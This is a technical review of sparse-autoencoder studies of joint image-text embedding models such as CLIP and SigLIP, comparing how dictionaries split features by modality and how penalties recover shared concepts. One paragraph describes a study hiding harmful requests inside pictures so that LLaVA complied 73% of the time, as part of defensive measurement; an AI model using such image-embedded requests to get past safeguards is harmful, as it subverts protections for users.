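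### Two scores for a joint dictionary

Papadimitriou and colleagues trained dictionaries on both image and text embeddings from four models: CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and AIMv2, which learns by predicting the next part of a sequence. From each model they collected 600,000 embeddings of pictures and captions from COCO. For most of the study they used BatchTopK, the best of the five methods they compared, with a standard dictionary of 4,096 features and five active per embedding.

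The modality score measures which kind of input uses a feature. If $z_i$ is the activation of feature $i$, the score is

$$\text{modality}_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{img}}[z_i]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{img}}[z_i] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{txt}}[z_i]} .$$

A feature with an average activation of 0.060 on pictures and 0.002 on captions scores 0.97, and one that averages 0.030 on both scores 0.5. The formula averages over pictures and captions separately, so having more captions than pictures doesn't bias the score.

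The bridge score applies to a pair of features, and it does use the matching of pictures with captions. For feature $i$ on the picture and feature $j$ on the caption, it is

$$B_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\big[z_i^{\text{img}}\, z_j^{\text{txt}}\big] \cos(d_i, d_j) ,$$

where the average runs over matching pairs. Suppose an image feature for surfboards has activations of 0.8, 0.6, 0 and 0 on four pictures. Three text features might compare with it as follows.

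| Text feature | Activations on the four captions | Co-activation | Cosine | Bridge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surfing | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.175 | 0.4 | 0.070 |
| Beaches | 0.6, 0.4, 0.7, 0 | 0.180 | 0.1 | 0.018 |
| Snowboards | 0, 0, 0, 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Co-activation alone would slightly favour beaches, and direction alone would favour snowboards. Only the surfing feature does well on both.

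The bridge score also has a useful interpretation that follows from its definition. Write the reconstructed picture as $\hat x = \sum_i z_i^{\text{img}} d_i$ and the reconstructed caption as $\hat y = \sum_j z_j^{\text{txt}} d_j$, with every direction of length 1. Then

$$\sum_{i,j} B_{ij} = \mathbb{E}[\hat x \cdot \hat y] ,$$

so each bridge score is one pair's contribution to the average similarity between a picture and its own caption. A model can match pictures with captions even if no feature is active on both, as long as enough pairs of *different* features contribute.

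A pair of features can have a high bridge score without helping to match pictures to captions. If one feature is active on every picture and the other on every caption, they contribute equally to right and wrong pairings. Subtracting the score that the same two features get when pictures and captions are paired at random would correct for this. The score also grows with how often the features are active, so a perfect match between two rare features can rank below a loose match between two common ones.

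### Nearly every feature belongs to one modality

In all four models, most features had modality scores close to 0 or 1, and a smaller group had scores around 0.5. When Papadimitriou and colleagues weighted each feature by its energy, the group around 0.5 almost disappeared, so the features that contribute most to the reconstruction are active almost only on images or almost only on captions.

Some single-modality features are unsurprising. One text feature in SigLIP was active on captions with words such as "maybe", "probably" and "shouldn't", which express something a photograph can't show. One image feature in CLIP was active on old outdoor photographs with rounded edges, which people seldom mention in captions. A good dictionary should contain some features like these. But SigLIP also had a text feature for "blue", which is easy to see in pictures.

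Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026) formally define a split dictionary in *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders*. In the strict form, the sparse codes of a picture and a text never share an active feature. They trained a standard TopK autoencoder on CLIP embeddings from CC3M, a collection of captioned web pictures, and also found that many features were active on only one modality. To measure the consequences, they labelled pictures with CLIP by comparing the sparse codes of pictures and class names instead of the original embeddings.

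| Accuracy, % | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP embeddings | 91.6 | 68.7 | 68.6 |
| TopK codes | 65.7 | 41.8 | 30.3 |
| BatchTopK codes | 65.7 | 27.7 | 17.8 |
| Matryoshka codes | 58.7 | 16.6 | 18.5 |
| Random guessing | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |

Comparing two sparse codes counts only the features active in both. If the dictionary were completely split, with no features shared between images and text, every class name would have zero similarity to every picture, and accuracy would be at chance. The real dictionaries score well above chance, so they contain some shared features, but too few to preserve most of CLIP's ability on ImageNet. Reconstruction error probably explains only a small part of the loss, because Rao and colleagues' classifier, which used image codes alone, was less than half a point worse on ImageNet than a probe on the original embeddings.

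### Which features come back in a second run

To check whether the split was an accident of one training run, Papadimitriou and colleagues trained five autoencoders on the same SigLIP 2 embeddings with different random seeds and matched their features as closely as possible. The average cosine similarity between matched features was only 0.16 over all 4,096 features, but 0.92 over the 512 with the most energy in each run. Those 512 had about 99% of the total energy.

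The top 512 features are an eighth of the dictionary and average 0.92, so they contribute 0.115 to the overall average of 0.16. The other 3,584 therefore can't average more than about 0.05, which means they hardly recur. Some of them still had clear meanings, such as yaks or Valentine's Day hearts, but the features that did recur represented more common things, such as "red" or "two women". A single dictionary can therefore be trusted to show whether common concepts have separate image and text features, but not whether rare ones do.

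The balance of the training data could also have produced the split. Papadimitriou and colleagues trained dictionaries on seven mixtures, ranging from five image embeddings per text embedding to five text embeddings per image embedding. Increasing the share of either modality produced more features for that modality, but the most energetic features of both kinds stayed much the same. This evidence is less exact than the comparison of seeds because it comes from two-dimensional maps of the dictionaries rather than a stability score.

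### Pairs of features that connect pictures and captions

If the energetic features are nearly all single-modality, they might only indicate whether the input is a picture or a text. Papadimitriou and colleagues tested this by projecting the embeddings onto each feature's direction and measuring how accurately the resulting number separated pictures from captions. An accuracy of 100% means the direction separates them perfectly, and 50% means it carries no information about modality.

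Many of the features with the most energy were near 100%. But a substantial number were close to 50%, especially in CLIP and AIMv2, and these had a significant share of the energy. Their directions are almost perpendicular to the subspace that separates images from text. Papadimitriou and colleagues conclude that these features largely encode meaning shared by images and text.

This test is not enough to support that conclusion. In a 512-dimensional space, the size used by smaller CLIP models, a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.04 with the direction of the modality gap, so most directions are nearly at right angles to it. The test shows that a feature is more than a marker of modality, but a purely visual feature, such as one for rounded photo edges, could still pass.

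A direction can be almost neutral between pictures and captions while its feature is active on only one of them. Papadimitriou and colleagues attribute this to the sparsity rule, which keeps only the highest values. Suppose the inner product with some direction averages 0.10 for captions and 0.06 for pictures, and both distributions are bell-shaped with a standard deviation of 0.04. The best classifier based on this direction is right only 69% of the time. But if the feature is active only above 0.20, it will be active on about 62 in 10,000 captions and 2 in 10,000 pictures. Its modality score is then about 0.04, so it looks like a pure text feature.

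The bridge scores give better evidence of shared meaning, because they depend on which captions belong to which pictures. An image feature for surfboards had high scores with a group of text features for related descriptions. Another image feature in SigLIP was active on pictures of many disorganised things. Its highest-scoring text features were active on captions about a large group of vases, several sandwiches or a line of elephants. These captions have little in common except the idea of "several", so Papadimitriou and colleagues infer that SigLIP represents this abstract idea in both images and text.

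The examples are persuasive, but the authors chose them. Researchers could test the method systematically by hiding the captions, using the bridge scores to predict which text features should be active for a new picture, and comparing that prediction with one based on co-activation alone. The comparison would show how much the similarity of directions adds to the prediction.

### A different count of cross-modal features

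Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment*, also sorted CLIP's features by modality, yet they describe the cross-modal group as the majority. Their modality dominance score, computed over $M$ matching pairs, is

$$R_d = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|x_{m,d}|}{|x_{m,d}| + |y_{m,d}|} ,$$

where $x_{m,d}$ and $y_{m,d}$ are the values of feature $d$ on picture $m$ and its caption. As with the modality score, values near 1 indicate images and values near 0 indicate text.

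Much of the disagreement comes from what they count. Yan and colleagues first applied the score to the 1,024 coordinates of CLIP's embeddings, without a dictionary. These coordinates are almost never exactly zero, so they are nearly always active for both images and captions. The formula also ignores signs, so a coordinate that equals 0.03 on every image and −0.03 on every caption scores 0.5 even though it separates the two perfectly.

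The cutoffs matter even more. Yan and colleagues call a feature image-dominant if its score is more than one standard deviation above the average, text-dominant if it is more than one below, and cross-modal otherwise. About 68% of the values in any bell-shaped distribution are within one standard deviation of the average, so this rule would classify most features as cross-modal even if every score were between 0.8 and 0.9. Papadimitriou and colleagues interpret their scores on the fixed scale from 0 to 1, so the two proportions are not comparable.

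The majority is not consistent within the study either. In one experiment on a larger CLIP model, Yan and colleagues removed each group in turn, and the groups contained 426 image-dominant, 554 text-dominant and only 44 cross-modal coordinates. These counts cannot follow from the stated rule. The 426 scores in the upper group would have to be about 1.2 standard deviations above the average, on average, to balance the 554 below it, and the variance would then be at least 18% larger than the variance used to set the cutoffs. It is safer not to draw any conclusion from this study about what share of CLIP's features is cross-modal.

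Removing either group of coordinates had a small effect. Without the image-dominant coordinates, accuracy at classifying pictures fell from 77.6% to 75.0%, compared with 75.7% after removing the same number at random. Without the text-dominant coordinates, accuracy at classifying texts fell from 71.3% to 68.3%, compared with 69.3% after random removal. As expected, removing each group lowered accuracy more than random removal did, but most of the loss comes from removing so many coordinates.

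Yan and colleagues trained a TopK autoencoder on CLIP with 1,024 features, 32 of them active at a time. Its features were more modality-specific than CLIP's own coordinates, and the two studies agree on this point. A dictionary of that size has less room for separate image and text versions of each concept than one with 4,096 features, so its features may well be less split by modality, but nobody has tested this by varying only the size.

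Another of their experiments suggests that the labels should not be taken too literally. They hid harmful requests in harmless-looking pictures and gave the pictures to LLaVA, which complied in 73% of attempts. They then altered the pictures so that selected coordinates of their CLIP embeddings matched those of a picture with a friendly message. Matching text-dominant coordinates lowered the success rate to 25%, cross-modal ones to 35% and image-dominant ones to 63%. Coordinates that are stronger on captions evidently carry a good deal of meaning for pictures as well. However, the hidden requests came from pictures of written text, so the image encoder may have been responding to written words, as the Spider-Man neuron does.

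### Whether the split belongs to the model

The split recurs across four models and several autoencoders, so it is a reliable result of applying standard methods to these embeddings. A text feature for "blue" may therefore not be active on pictures of blue things, and increasing it may not make an image embedding more like the embedding of such a picture.

Conclusions about CLIP itself are harder to draw, because the same embeddings can have both a split and a shared description. Let $s$, $g$ and $h$ be unit vectors at right angles, and suppose that a picture of a dog has the embedding $s + g$ and its caption $s + h$. One dictionary has the directions $(s+g)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(s+h)/\sqrt{2}$. The picture activates the first feature and the caption activates the second, so this dictionary is completely split. Another dictionary has the directions $s$, $g$ and $h$, so both inputs activate $s$.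 Both dictionaries reconstruct the embeddings perfectly, and the cosine between picture and caption is 0.5 in both cases. The first dictionary needs only one active feature per input, so a sparsity rule tends to favour it.

Kaushik and colleagues prove a more general version of this. If every picture has a positive similarity to its caption and a split dictionary can represent both, then there is a larger dictionary in which each matching pair shares a feature, with one more active feature per input. The proof adds one direction for every pair in the data, which would mean hundreds of thousands of extra features for a collection like COCO. It therefore shows that the split is avoidable, but not that a compact set of shared concepts exists.

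Artificial data allow a direct check because the true features are known. In *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings*, Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) generated pairs of embeddings that imitated CLIP's similarities. An autoencoder trained only on reconstruction recovered the true pattern of activations with a matching accuracy of 0.82 when the shared concepts had different directions in the two modalities, but only 0.29 when each shared concept had one direction for both. Adding a loss that rewards similar codes for matching pairs raised the lower figure to 0.52. A standard autoencoder can therefore miss shared features, so a dictionary split into image and text features is weak evidence that a model has none.

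The choice of encoder also matters on real embeddings. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) report in *From Flat to Hierarchical* that a matching pursuit autoencoder finds multimodal features that standard autoencoders miss in models such as CLIP. This method subtracts each feature's contribution from the embedding before selecting the next feature. After the first steps remove what distinguishes pictures from captions, the remainders may be similar enough to activate the same features.

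Researchers also disagree about which features match pictures with captions. Papadimitriou and colleagues attribute the matching to pairs of single-modality features. Dhimoïla and colleagues, using a dictionary trained with their added loss, found that the shared features carried all of the matching signal and that the single-modality ones accounted for the modality gap. In the example with $s$, $g$ and $h$, each account is correct for its own dictionary. That example assumes that the picture and the caption contain exactly the same direction for "dog". Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) dispute this assumption in *Same Concept, Different Directions*.

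## Training one dictionary to serve both images and text

Even if a photograph of a dog and its caption share a direction for "dog", a standard autoencoder is unlikely to learn it, because separate image and text features need fewer activations. On this view, the split comes from the training objective, so Kaushik et al. and Dhimoïla et al. both changed the objective in early 2026. They train on matching pairs and add a loss term that is lower when a picture and its caption activate the same features.

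### Rewriting a split dictionary

Kaushik and colleagues' proof that a dictionary need not be split uses a short construction. Let a picture activate an image feature $d_a$ and its caption a text feature $d_b$, both with strength 1, and let the cosine between the two directions be 0.5. The text direction then has a part along $d_a$ and a part at right angles to it:

$$d_b = 0.5\,d_a + 0.87\,d_{\text{new}} .$$

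Once $d_{\text{new}}$ is in the dictionary, $d_a$ and $d_{\text{new}}$ can replace $d_b$ in the caption's decomposition without any error, and the caption then shares $d_a$ with the picture. The same step works for every matching pair with positive similarity, because that similarity is a sum of contributions from pairs of features, so at least one contribution must be positive.

The proof adds one new direction per pair, which is the most that could be needed. All captions that involve the same two features can share a new direction, because $d_{\text{new}}$ depends only on $d_a$ and $d_b$. It is unknown how many directions a real collection would need.

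The overlap that the proof guarantees may also be very small. If a pair has a similarity of 0.3 and the strengths in each code add up to 3, the proof guarantees only that some image feature and some text feature have a cosine of at least 0.3/(3 × 3), or 0.033. The two features need not have the same meaning either, since the construction could rewrite a text feature for surfing in terms of an image feature for beaches. Finding out whether a dictionary of ordinary size can contain shared *concepts* therefore requires training one.

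### The group-sparse penalty

For a picture $x$ and its caption $y$, Kaushik and colleagues minimise

$$\lVert x - \hat x \rVert^2 + \lVert y - \hat y \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i \sqrt{(z_i^{\text{img}})^2 + (z_i^{\text{txt}})^2} ,$$

where the last term is the group-sparse penalty. A dictionary with only two features is enough to see its effect.

| | Picture's code | Caption's code | Total activation | Group-sparse penalty |
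|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate features | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| One shared feature | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 2 | 1.41 |
| Separate features, weak caption | (1, 0) | (0, 0.5) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| One shared feature, weak caption | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0) | 1.5 | 1.12 |

The group-sparse penalty is lower when the pair shares a feature, unlike the ordinary ReLU penalty, which depends only on total activation. But the group-sparse penalty also falls when all the activations shrink, so a large $\lambda$ switches features off. Kaushik and colleagues tried four values of $\lambda$ and kept 0.05, the largest at which codes still had their full 32 active features on average.

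They also hide a random fifth of the dictionary from each training pair before the TopK step, using the same mask for the picture and the caption. Suppose dog pictures normally activate one feature and dog captions another. In 16% of cases (0.2 × 0.8), the mask hides the caption's feature but not the picture's, so the caption may activate the picture's feature instead, which trains that feature on text. Masking can also let TopK select features that would otherwise never activate.

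In a third change, which gets less attention in the paper, the new autoencoder subtracts one learned offset from pictures and another from captions before encoding, and adds them back after decoding. The standard autoencoder, as Kaushik and colleagues define it, uses a single offset for both. In the earlier example, where a picture is $s + g$ and its caption is $s + h$, two offsets could remove $g$ and $h$ if $g$ were the same for every picture and $h$ the same for every caption. The encoder would then receive $s$ for both inputs, with no penalty needed. The comparison omits a standard autoencoder with two offsets, which would show how much of the improvement comes from this change alone.

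### How much of CLIP's matching ability survives

Kaushik and colleagues put the new codes through the same labelling test as the standard ones, using dictionaries of 8,192 features.

| Accuracy, % | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard TopK codes | 65.7 | 41.8 | 30.3 |
| With the group-sparse penalty | 80.8 | 52.6 | 35.4 |
| With the penalty and the mask | 84.2 | 55.4 | 37.3 |
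| Original CLIP embeddings | 91.6 | 68.7 | 68.6 |

The full method recovers about 70% of what the standard codes lose on CIFAR-10, half on CIFAR-100 and less than a fifth on ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, such as ships and frogs, so a few shared features for common things help a lot. ImageNet requires a model to distinguish many similar animals, and the features shared by pictures and class names mostly don't capture those finer distinctions.

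Part of the ImageNet loss comes from allowing so few active features. In another experiment with a weaker penalty and mask, allowing 64 active features instead of 16 in a dictionary of 4,096 raised accuracy from 32.1% to 43.6%. The standard autoencoder gained less, from 29.5% to 32.6%. Dictionary size mattered less. With 32 active features, standard codes reached 33.5% in a dictionary of 2,048 features and 29.5% in one of 8,192, so the smaller dictionary was slightly less split.

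The benefit also depends on the model. For SigLIP 2, ImageNet accuracy rose only from 45.1% to 48.1%, and CIFAR-10 accuracy fell from 91.8% to 90.6%. For AIMv2, ImageNet accuracy rose from 44.3% to 52.2%. These runs used the weaker penalty and mask, so the method may be capable of larger gains. But standard codes were already far better for SigLIP 2 than for CLIP, so the method also had less of a split to repair.

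Kaushik and colleagues also count the features that are active on both modalities, but their criterion is too loose for the count to mean much. A feature qualifies if it is active on at least one picture and at least one caption among 10,000 pairs. In SigLIP 2, the count more than doubled, from 3,206 to 6,972 of 12,288 features, mainly because features that had never been active came into use. A standard dictionary trained on CLIP embeddings from COCO had 5,364 of its 8,192 features in this group, and its codes still reached only 18.9% on ImageNet.

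Their extension of the monosemanticity score is stricter because it compares the pictures that activate a feature with the captions that activate it. A feature active on only one modality scores 0, and one active on unrelated pictures and captions scores low. Many more features scored high with the penalty than without it, and the mask raised the number further.

### Music and its descriptions

The method is not specific to images. Kaushik and colleagues applied it to a music-adapted version of CLAP, a joint embedding model for audio and text.

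| | Genre accuracy, % | Instrument accuracy, % | Retrieval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard TopK codes | 37.6 | 26.5 | 0.023 |
| With the group-sparse penalty | 70.5 | 30.3 | 0.050 |
| With the penalty and the mask | 67.2 | 35.4 | 0.061 |
| Original CLAP embeddings | 71.0 | 33.9 | 0.075 |

The retrieval score is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the right clip, so it would be 0.05 if the right clip always came twentieth. The penalised codes nearly match the original embeddings on genres, and the masked version slightly beats the embeddings on instruments. The improvement over standard codes is much larger on genres than any improvement seen with images. This may be because distinguishing ten or so genres takes only a few shared features, as with CIFAR-10.

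If text and audio share a feature in this way, changing that feature in a text's encoding should change which audio the text retrieves. Kaushik and colleagues encoded the request "A peaceful song", increased a feature named "violin" and searched a music collection with the result. At a moderate setting the top clip had a violin in the background, and at a high setting the violin was the main instrument. This is a single demonstration, though they report similar success with features for reggae, jazz and the organ.

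### Explaining a "blonde" classifier

Many uses of a dictionary depend on naming its features, and a split dictionary makes naming harder. Kaushik and colleagues trained a linear classifier to recognise blonde hair from CLIP embeddings of celebrity photographs. If $\theta$ is the classifier's direction, its score for an image is approximately

$$\theta \cdot x \approx \sum_i z_i\,(d_i \cdot \theta) ,$$

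so the features with the largest $d_i \cdot \theta$ push hardest towards the answer "blonde". They named each feature after the nearest word or phrase in CLIP's space, as Rao and colleagues had done.

With the standard dictionary, the top seven names were "beautiful blonde", "golden retriever", "cactus", "polar bear", "bleach", "heron" and "Australian shepherd". With the new dictionary, they were "beautiful blonde" (twice), "blond girl", "golden retriever", "britney spears", "blonde woman" and "young blonde". The second list is easier to understand, and it suggests that the classifier relies partly on gender, a known flaw in such classifiers.

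The classifier is the same in both cases, so only its explanation has improved. Some of the improvement probably comes from better names. A feature that is active only on images may point in a direction that no phrase matches well, and "cactus" may be only the closest phrase available. The ranking also ignores whether a feature is ever active on the photographs being classified. "Golden retriever" is in both lists, although the photographs are portraits of people. Multiplying each $d_i \cdot \theta$ by the feature's average activation on these portraits would probably remove it.

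### Equal energy and matching pursuit

Dhimoïla and colleagues start from an assumption about what a shared concept should look like in the data. If feature $k$ stands for something that pictures and captions both express, its energy, here the average squared activation, should be equal in the two:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{img}}[z_k^2] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{txt}}[z_k^2] .$$

They call this the Iso-Energy Assumption. It concerns only averages, so anyone could check it on images and captions that aren't paired, but this also makes it a weak criterion. A feature that is active on dogs in images and on cats in captions could satisfy it perfectly, while a feature for the sky could violate it because many photographs show sky that their captions don't mention.

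Their training method is more demanding than the assumption. It rescales the code of each picture and each caption to length 1, giving $\bar z^{\text{img}}$ and $\bar z^{\text{txt}}$, and adds the following term to the loss for a batch of $b$ matching pairs:

$$-\frac{\beta}{b} \sum_{n=1}^{b} \bar z_n^{\text{img}} \cdot \bar z_n^{\text{txt}} .$$

The term is lowest when every picture has the same code as its own caption, apart from overall strength. A dog feature that is active on cat captions would not lower it. The method therefore relies on knowing which caption belongs to which picture, as Kaushik and colleagues' method does, so its results are evidence about training on matched pairs more than about equal energy.

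The term raises the similarity of matching pairs but, unlike contrastive training, does not lower the similarity of mismatched ones, so a feature that is strongly active on every input also satisfies it. When Dhimoïla and colleagues varied $\beta$ on CLIP, the term had almost no effect below 0.0001, and always-active features appeared in every run above 0.001. They choose the largest $\beta$ that lowers the share of variance explained by less than 0.05, and they list sensitivity to $\beta$ among the limits of their method.

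For the encoder they use matching pursuit, an old algorithm from signal processing that *From Flat to Hierarchical* turned into a sparse autoencoder. A standard encoder computes all the activations at once. Matching pursuit starts with the remainder $r = a$ and repeats two steps:

$$i = \arg\max_j |d_j \cdot r|, \qquad z_i = d_i \cdot r, \quad r \leftarrow r - z_i d_i .$$

Matching pursuit picks the direction that best matches what is still unexplained, subtracts that direction's contribution and repeats. In the earlier example, the three directions are at 0, 60 and 120 degrees and the vector is $a = 2d_1 + d_2$. Matching pursuit first selects $d_1$ with a strength of 2.5. The remainder has an inner product of 0.75 with both $d_2$ and $d_3$, and choosing either leaves a squared error of 0.19, much lower than the 1.75 for plain TopK. But because the inner products are equal, the method has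 no basis for choosing the correct direction, $d_2$, over $d_3$.

Every step reduces the error or leaves it unchanged, so a user can run more or fewer steps after training without making a new dictionary. But encoding is slower because the steps have to run in sequence.

On CLIP and the other joint models, the method learned a small group of high-energy features for each modality. The directions within a group were nearly parallel, with an average cosine above 0.9, and no two were ever active on the same input. Each group was active on about half of all inputs, or nearly every input of its own modality. These features act much like Kaushik and colleagues' two offsets, because a single step of the pursuit removes most of what all images or all captions have in common.

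### Does the penalty invent shared features?

A loss that favours agreement between the modalities might create it where none exists. Dhimoïla and colleagues tested this on the artificial embeddings they had used to show that a standard autoencoder can miss shared features. In one version, each shared concept had clearly different directions in the two modalities, so a correct dictionary would need two features for it. Autoencoders with and without the penalty recovered the pattern of activations about equally well, with matching accuracies of 0.81 and 0.83, so the penalty had not merged features that should be separate.

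In the other version, where each shared concept had nearly the same direction in both modalities, the penalty reduced the distance between the learned and true sets of directions from 0.40 to 0.18. All the autoencoders explained at least 99% of the variance, so reconstruction error would not have shown which dictionary was better.

Matching accuracy there reached only 0.52 with the penalty, even when the correct number of features and sparsity were given in advance. The reassuring result also comes from weak penalties, so it doesn't rule out false agreement at stronger ones, where the always-active features show that the penalty can distort a dictionary.

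### Results for six models

Dhimoïla and colleagues then trained both versions on a million captioned web images from LAION, using six joint embedding models. OpenCLIP is an independent reproduction of CLIP, and "large" refers to the bigger version of a model.

Their alignment ratio is based on the bridge score, which measures how much an image feature and a text feature together contribute to the similarity of matching image-text pairs. The ratio divides the total score of feature pairs that include at least one shared feature by the total score of pairs of single-modality features. A ratio above 1 means that pairs with a shared feature account for more than half of the similarity. The recall test measures how often the nearest of 256 candidates is the right match, and the last column gives the drop in recall when the researchers remove all single-modality features. Each cell shows the value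 without the penalty, then with it.

| Model | Variance explained, % | Alignment ratio | Recall lost, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.9 → 83.7 | 0.327 → 4.232 | 22.4 → 12.5 |
| CLIP, large | 79.3 → 78.7 | 1.566 → 4.086 | 3.9 → 2.1 |
| OpenCLIP | 75.4 → 74.2 | 4.072 → 16.02 | 3.7 → 1.8 |
| OpenCLIP, large | 75.5 → 74.7 | 8.737 → 16.58 | 0.1 → 0.0 |
| SigLIP | 78.8 → 78.4 | 1.370 → 2.182 | 2.3 → 0.6 |
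| SigLIP 2 | 88.4 → 88.5 | 0.713 → 1.475 | 0.7 → −0.6 |

The penalty raises the ratio for every model and makes reconstruction only slightly worse. The ratio grows thirteenfold for the smaller CLIP model and by a factor of between 1.6 and 4 for the other five, so the paper's summary that it grows by more than an order of magnitude across models is true only of the smaller CLIP model. Shared features are involved in about 81% of the similarity at a ratio of 4.2, but only about 60% at SigLIP 2's ratio of 1.475.

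The measure also defines shared features broadly. A feature counts as shared if 5% to 95% of its energy comes from images, so it could have up to 19 times as much energy on images as on captions. Dhimoïla and colleagues argue that the cutoff makes little difference because, for most features, the fraction of energy from images is close to 0, 0.5 or 1.

The choice of baseline matters more. Dhimoïla and colleagues also trained other kinds of autoencoder on the smaller CLIP model, with the same dictionary size and target sparsity.

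| Autoencoder | Variance explained, % | Alignment ratio | Recall lost, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 69 | 0.46 | 13.4 |
| BatchTopK | 78 | 0.97 | 5 |
| TopK | 78 | 1.98 | 5 |
| Matching pursuit | 86 | 0.33 | 22 |
| Matching pursuit with penalty | 84 | 4.23 | 12 |

Without the penalty, matching pursuit has the lowest alignment ratio of any method, which is hard to reconcile with the finding in *From Flat to Hierarchical* that it uncovers multimodal features other methods miss. An ordinary TopK autoencoder already has a ratio of 1.98, and removing its single-modality features reduces recall less than it does for penalised matching pursuit. In a dictionary eight times larger with 50 active features, BatchTopK had a ratio of 2.71 without any penalty, and penalised matching pursuit had 2.69. Much of the thirteenfold rise on CLIP therefore comes from an unusually low starting point. Adding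 the penalty to a TopK autoencoder would have been a more informative test.

### Closing the modality gap by removing features

Once a dictionary separates shared features from single-modality ones, we can delete the single-modality features and rebuild the embeddings from the rest. In the example with $s + g$ and $s + h$, deleting $g$ and $h$ moves the picture and the caption to the same point, $s$. This need not change which caption matches the picture best, because $g$ contributes nothing to the picture's inner products with the captions as long as it is at right angles to everything in them.

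On LAION, this reduced the distance between the centres of CLIP's image and text embeddings from 0.72 to 0.04, but recall fell from 88.2% to 76.0%. Recall for the other five models changed far less, ranging from a loss of 1.9 points to a gain of 0.6. On COCO, which the dictionaries were not trained on, the six models lost an average of 5.2 points.

These figures compare the filtered embeddings with the dictionary's full reconstruction, not with the original embeddings. Dhimoïla and colleagues acknowledge this limit too, and it is a serious one. Using only class descriptions, CLIP labels 60% of ImageNet pictures correctly. Accuracy falls to 35% with the full reconstruction, and deleting single-modality features lowers it only to 34%. The sparse code had therefore lost much of the information in CLIP's embeddings before any filtering.

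Subtracting each modality's average (centring), as SpLiCE does, is a much simpler way to bring the centres together. Someone who only wants better search results can do this and doesn't need a dictionary. In their main text, Dhimoïla and colleagues compare filtering with a different method, which moves both centres to the midpoint between them and lowers recall badly. Their appendix includes centring, which raised average recall by 1.0 point, while filtering lowered it by 2.6. *Closing the Modality Gap for Mixed Modality Search* (2025) likewise reports that centring considerably improves searches through collections that mix images and texts.

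Filtering makes the two kinds of embedding harder to tell apart than centring does. After centring, a linear classifier can no longer separate CLIP's pictures from its captions, but a test based on the distance to the tenth-nearest picture still identifies 99% of them correctly. This is because pictures vary in ways that captions don't, which an average cannot capture. After filtering, the same test is right 63% of the time, and guessing would be right 50% of the time. Filtering also transfers better to new data. With averages computed on LAION, the distance between the centres of CLIP's picture and caption embeddings on COCO was 0.35 after centring and 0.15 after filtering.

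This matters when someone wants to edit an image embedding with words. Dhimoïla and colleagues give the example of a picture of a ruby and the instruction "is not red but blue", which should lead to a sapphire. Adding the whole text embedding to the image embedding also adds the features that mark it as text, so the sum lies in a region with no image embeddings. Adding only the instruction's shared features changes the colour and keeps the result among the image embeddings.

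They tested the idea on FashionIQ, a set of clothing photographs with descriptions of how one item differs from another. The distance test distinguished CLIP queries from real pictures 97% of the time with ordinary addition, but 77% of the time when they added only shared features. For SigLIP 2 the figure fell from 99% to 61%. But adding only shared features barely improved retrieval of the right item. The retrieval score rose from 0.681 to 0.683 for CLIP and from 0.794 to 0.812 for SigLIP, the largest gain of the six. More realistic embeddings might help more in a task that uses the edited embedding itself, such as generating a picture from it.

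### Which features match pictures with captions

The alignment ratios help explain why Dhimoïla and colleagues attribute the matching to shared features, while Papadimitriou and colleagues attribute it to pairs of single-modality features. Without the penalty, the ratio is below 1 for CLIP and SigLIP 2, so most of the similarity in those dictionaries comes from pairs of single-modality features, as Papadimitriou and colleagues would expect. With the penalty, most of it comes from shared features.

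Removing features is a better test of their role in matching images to text than adding up their contributions to similarity, because a pair of features can raise the similarity of right and wrong matches alike. SigLIP 2 seems to be such a case. In its standard dictionary, single-modality pairs account for more than half of the similarity, but deleting them lowers recall by only 0.7 points. They can't have contributed much to matching, although SigLIP 2's recall on this data was only about 31% to begin with, so it had less room to fall.

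The BatchTopK result is the most relevant to Papadimitriou and colleagues' account, since they used the same kind of autoencoder with the same number of features. On CLIP, deleting every single-modality feature lowered recall by about 5 points, even though training had not favoured shared features. This suggests that ordinary dictionaries contain more useful shared features than one would expect from their modality scores. However, Papadimitriou and colleagues allowed five active features per input instead of 20. With so few, there may be room only for the most energetic features, which are nearly all single-modality.

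Dhimoïla and colleagues' claim that shared features carry the entire matching signal is too strong for the smaller CLIP model, where deleting single-modality features lowers recall by 12 points even after training with the penalty. The claim fits the large OpenCLIP model well, but the standard dictionary also loses almost nothing there. The evidence supports the weaker claim that, in most of these models, a dictionary's shared features alone can match images and text nearly as well as its full reconstruction can. Dhimoïla and colleagues studied only models with separate image and text encoders, and they leave open whether the same holds for models that generate text or mix the two modalities internally.

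Both methods also give a picture and its caption the same direction for each shared feature. If the model uses slightly different directions for the two, as Lee and colleagues argue, both penalties increase agreement between picture and caption but make reconstruction less accurate.

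## Whether a concept has the same direction in images and in text

Both penalties are based on the assumption that a photograph of a dog and the word "dog" share a direction that standard training fails to find. Lee and colleagues tested this assumption in June 2026 and rejected it. They argue that CLIP and similar models encode a concept along two directions, one for images and one for text. If they are right, a dictionary with separate image and text features would describe the model accurately, and forcing a picture and its caption onto one feature would distort both.

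### Measuring the angle

A single dictionary trained on both modalities can't settle the matter, because its sparsity rule might cause the split. Lee and colleagues therefore trained two dictionaries for each model, one on the image embeddings of COCO and the other on the text embeddings. Each had 8,192 features, with eight active at a time. For every image feature $i$ and text feature $j$ they computed the correlation $c_{ij}$ between the two activations over matching pairs. A high correlation suggests that the two features represent the same concept. They then compared the features' directions using the cosine distance

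$$1 - \cos\big(d_i^{\text{img}}, d_j^{\text{txt}}\big) ,$$

which is 0 for identical directions and 1 for directions at right angles.

In CLIP, an image feature and a text feature for baseball had a correlation of 0.67 and a cosine distance of 0.42, which is an angle of about 55 degrees. A pair for police officers had a cosine distance of 0.50, or 60 degrees. Two random directions in a space of this size would be almost 90 degrees apart, so the paired features are clearly related but far from parallel.

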